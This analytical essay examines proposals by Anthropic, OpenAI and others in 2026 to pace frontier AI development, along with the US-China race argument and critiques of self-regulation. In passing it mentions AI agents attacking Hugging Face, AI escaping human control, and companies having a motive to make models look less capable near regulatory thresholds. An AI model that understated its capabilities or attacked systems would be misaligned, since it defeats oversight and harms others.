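In September 2026 the White House science adviser reportedly replied to the laboratories that they were free to stop making their products if they feared them. In Cohen's argument, the poor person makes much the same point to the rich. A chief executive who warns that AI may escape human control while his own engineers build it can't describe its arrival as something he has no part in causing.

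Still, the remark doesn't address the executives' request for a way to slow down together. It also seems to conflict with the president's position that the country mustn't slow down because China would win. If every American laboratory accepted the adviser's invitation, the country would slow down far more than Amodei had proposed. The companies could also reply that the government is free to stop them.

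Chinese commentators described pacing as a Cold War tactic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to keep China out of global governance. This reading of his motives is harsh, but Amodei asked for tighter export controls in the same essay in which he asked for cooperation.

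In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate with people who had just called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He thought the United States and China should begin with what both stood to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their strategic arms talks.

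Even if the Chinese complaint is fair, it doesn't show what China would do if American companies slowed down. The civil servant in Uruguay can ask both Beijing and Washington that question. Kumari pointed out that countries like hers may have little influence over the rules if the two governments see AI mainly as a race.

### Promises to give way

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage before AGI might become a race without enough time for safety. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

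A company that keeps such a promise can tell the civil servant that it wants AGI to arrive safely and doesn't mind who builds it. But OpenAI's promise applies only if a rival is close to building AGI first and OpenAI judges that rival careful enough to help, so a rival can't trigger it by stopping. If every laboratory adopted the Charter and each thought itself the only careful one, none would ever stop competing to help another.

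In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI rejected the idea that society could or should stop developing AGI forever. In May of that year, it proposed something closer to mutual restraint in *Governance of superintelligence*, suggesting that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year and that an international authority should inspect the largest projects.

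OpenAI had described an agreed speed limit three years before Amodei's September essay, so we can look at what it did to bring one about. In May 2023 Altman urged a Senate committee to create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing about competition with China, he told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous.

Amodei gives a different reason for not slowing down in those years. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reason doesn't depend on rivals, so it would hold equally well if Anthropic had been the only laboratory. One could object that governments might have used the extra time to train inspectors and pass laws, neither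 of which required better models.

The employees' petition of July 2026 was an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among the signatories. Axios quoted another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people had to coordinate to survive it.

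Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited *When AI builds itself*, its June publication on using AI to develop better AI. It said this research showed the need for tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. A company that asks for such tools concedes that developers could slow down together, even if none could safely do so alone. However, signing the letter did not commit any signatory's employer to act.

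### Slowing by the size of the lead

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, an introduction to a French translation, contrasted the essay with Amodei's January view that slowing down was fundamentally impossible. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thought that the democracies could slow down somewhat even if authoritarian countries didn't, though neither of his reasons was new information about China.

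His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to start on voluntary standards without waiting for legislation. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones that each side could verify. Puel wrote that no laboratory had made a unilateral commitment like Anthropic's before, but called the company's measures modest.

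Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the full plan. Still, Anthropic had gone first on evaluators without knowing whether anyone would follow, and its closest rival promised to do the same almost immediately. On that point, at least, a rival did not simply carry on as before. (The promise proved harder to keep than to make. Mowshowitz wrote after the November essay that the laboratories had not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.)

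The plan came with a condition, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, which could otherwise pull ahead. He expects those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

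The time this condition allows is equal to the American companies' lead. Amodei later estimated that they were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If the lead is nine months, and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after 18 months. The Americans will have taken 18 months to make nine months' worth of progress, so they will have gained nine months. Slowing down by a different amount would change how long the lead lasted, but not the total time gained.

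In the September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". By his estimate of the lead, American companies could not gain much more than one year unless Chinese progress also slowed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese progress would slow, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. If Chinese progress fell to three quarters of its usual speed and American progress fell to half, a nine-month lead would last three years and provide 18 extra months. mtslive speculated that American laboratories might not lose their lead if they slowed down together.

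It is also hard to tell when a lead has run out. Bauschard asked what the United States would have to lead in, since one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and weapons. A new release can also reverse the ranking of the models within a month. He agreed with Amodei that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but he warned that a very large American lead might frighten Chinese leaders into acting, for example against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

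The condition does poorly on Cohen's test. Two rivals can both keep a promise to stop if the other stops, but they can't both slow down on condition that they stay ahead. If a Chinese laboratory adopted Amodei's rule, either it or Amodei's company would always have a reason to speed up.

Amodei has a safety reason for wanting a lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, he worried that if the United States and China were equally advanced, both would find it rational to keep pushing ahead. A country that is well ahead can spend some time on precautions without losing its lead. However, this argument only supports some country having a clear lead, so a Chinese official could use it too. To show that the country should be the United States, Amodei needs his further claim that authoritarian states would abuse the power. Anthropic makes that case in a paper describing two scenarios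 for 2028, where it says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

### 30 November

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, and Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement the same day. Both were for the public, but plainly also for rivals and legislators.

Amodei wrote that he had thought it right to build AI because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. He argued that a careful company can lower the risk by developing better methods and showing others that they work. He called this a "race to the top" and said explicitly that it did not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". As an example, he said that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies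 they had turned down. After a few had done so, he said, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice.

This is a better argument than the one about rivals, because it is about the good Anthropic does and doesn't rest on anyone else's bad behaviour. It is also harder to check. To know whether Anthropic has lowered the overall risk, we would have to weigh the practices other companies copied from it against how much it sped up the race. Mowshowitz thought the recruiting story described a real effect, but considered the practices at Anthropic's "top" still far from adequate.

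Amodei used the rival premise again when he argued against stopping altogether. He called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone, and guessed that he wouldn't. If that guess is right, Amodei's case against a pause would depend little on the premise about China and mainly on the benefits and his confidence in safety, so the civil servant should ask him about those.

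Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company might lengthen it over time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, noted that Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

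Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days absurdly short. He supposed that once AI was building its own successors, it might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Under the law Amodei proposes, the six waits would total 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. That is close to what he said in September he hoped to gain, if companies would otherwise have put each model to work immediately and could make little progress without it during the wait.

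Most of the delay would therefore come from the law rather than from Anthropic acting alone. Amodei seems to accept this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only way to get widespread compliance is to "enshrine it in law".

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Society could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. In an accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

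They also described the race much as a party to an assurance game would. They wrote that OpenAI increasingly has to make serious decisions about safety without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

OpenAI began publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time, to make laboratories easier to compare. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traced the idea to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted shared measures of progress. Scores from different companies mean little unless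 everyone uses the same texts and measures them the same way. A company near a threshold would also have a motive to make its models look worse than they are, so outside testers would probably have to run the test.

Altman and Brockman ended by saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Taken literally, this is incompatible with the race argument, because OpenAI would have to refuse to build it that way even if a more careless company were about to succeed. Williams thought George could refuse the job in much the same way. But OpenAI itself decides whether its approach gives up control. As with Amodei's promise to stop if he loses confidence, outsiders can't tell what evidence would be enough to make the company stop.

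A day earlier, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, had partly credited AI's improvement of itself for the company's faster releases, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Kavukcuoglu's predecessor, Demis Hassabis, had supported Amodei's plan in September, according to Alberto. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI can still truthfully say that a rival is speeding up.

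### Who gains from a slower race

Many people suspect that the leaders want to slow the race because they are winning it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was ahead, was preparing to sell shares, and was telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion. He didn't think the industry should police itself. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. UA.News called the share sale, at $81.3 billion, the largest in history.

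Others worry about how rules would affect newcomers. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argued that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and influence the rules. It also noted that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was research director, over fears about fake news that now look exaggerated. Freedom Bunker quoted Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, who complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it.

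These critics are right that a speed limit can help whoever is in front. If one company is three months ahead and everyone has to work at half speed, the next company needs six months to reach the same point. The leader then has three extra months to sell something nobody else has.

The waiting period would probably favour followers over the leader. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so the leader would have to wait before using its best model for research, while a follower with an equally strict rule could immediately use a model that only caught up. Diario TI reported that the law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies and would leave their liability for harm in place. A small start-up would face no new rules until it came close to the frontier, when it would need evaluators and lawyers as well as engineers.

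A company may benefit from a rule that the public needs. The maker of the safest car gains from compulsory crash tests, and we keep the tests without letting the company design them. Amodei also said that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gave the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Karpf and Amodei therefore agree that the public needs enforceable rules, but Karpf is much less willing to let Amodei shape them.

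### What a racer would have to add

Cohen never wrote down conditions for racers, but we can derive some from his test. A developer that defends its work by citing rivals is itself a rival in their arguments. It has to explain why it helps make the premise true for them. It could give a good explanation by showing that it goes on only because they do, and that it is trying to end the situation. (Its justification would still not be comprehensive unless the rivals had good explanations too.)

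To show that it keeps developing AI only because others do, a company needs to make a conditional commitment that outsiders can check. For example, it could promise to start no training run larger than its last one for six months if four named competitors do the same. Evaluators would check compliance every month, and the company could resume larger runs 30 days after they found a breach. Naming the competitors matters because a company that promises to stop only once every developer in the world has stopped will never have to stop if one of them is certain to refuse. A sincere company would also say what it would do if only some of the named competitors agreed.

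None of the published commitments goes this far. In 2018 OpenAI named a trigger but no way to check whether it had been met. The evaluators and the perplexity scores would help outsiders check a promise, but neither company has said which rivals would have to stop before it would stop too. Amodei's condition about China comes closer in one respect, because it specifies how much American companies could slow down without any agreement from Beijing.

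The developer must also try to make the rival premise false. Pressing for laws that bind every domestic competitor does this directly, so Anthropic's November proposals count in its favour. Better security also helps, because it makes it harder for rivals to steal models and build on them. UA.News reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and had begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may build some trust, but setting one up doesn't amount to offering to slow AI development.

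Finally, a developer who argues that others will build it anyway must not lobby to keep that true. We wouldn't accept "the kidnapper left us no choice" from parents who had campaigned against having a police force. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposed many state AI laws and warned that bad regulation would help China. The next year he signed a call for shared limits. He may well have changed his mind, but the public can ask whether he still funds campaigns against such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

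Anthropic's lobbying on China is harder to judge. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had stopped serving companies with majority owners in restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies operate, so it has given up some business itself. If export controls keep China well behind, they weaken the claim that China will overtake any American company that slows down. But they also give Chinese leaders a reason to build their own chips and to distrust any offer of cooperation. A developer that supports the controls could answer much of this objection by saying what China would have to do, and let inspectors check, before the developer would support lifting them.
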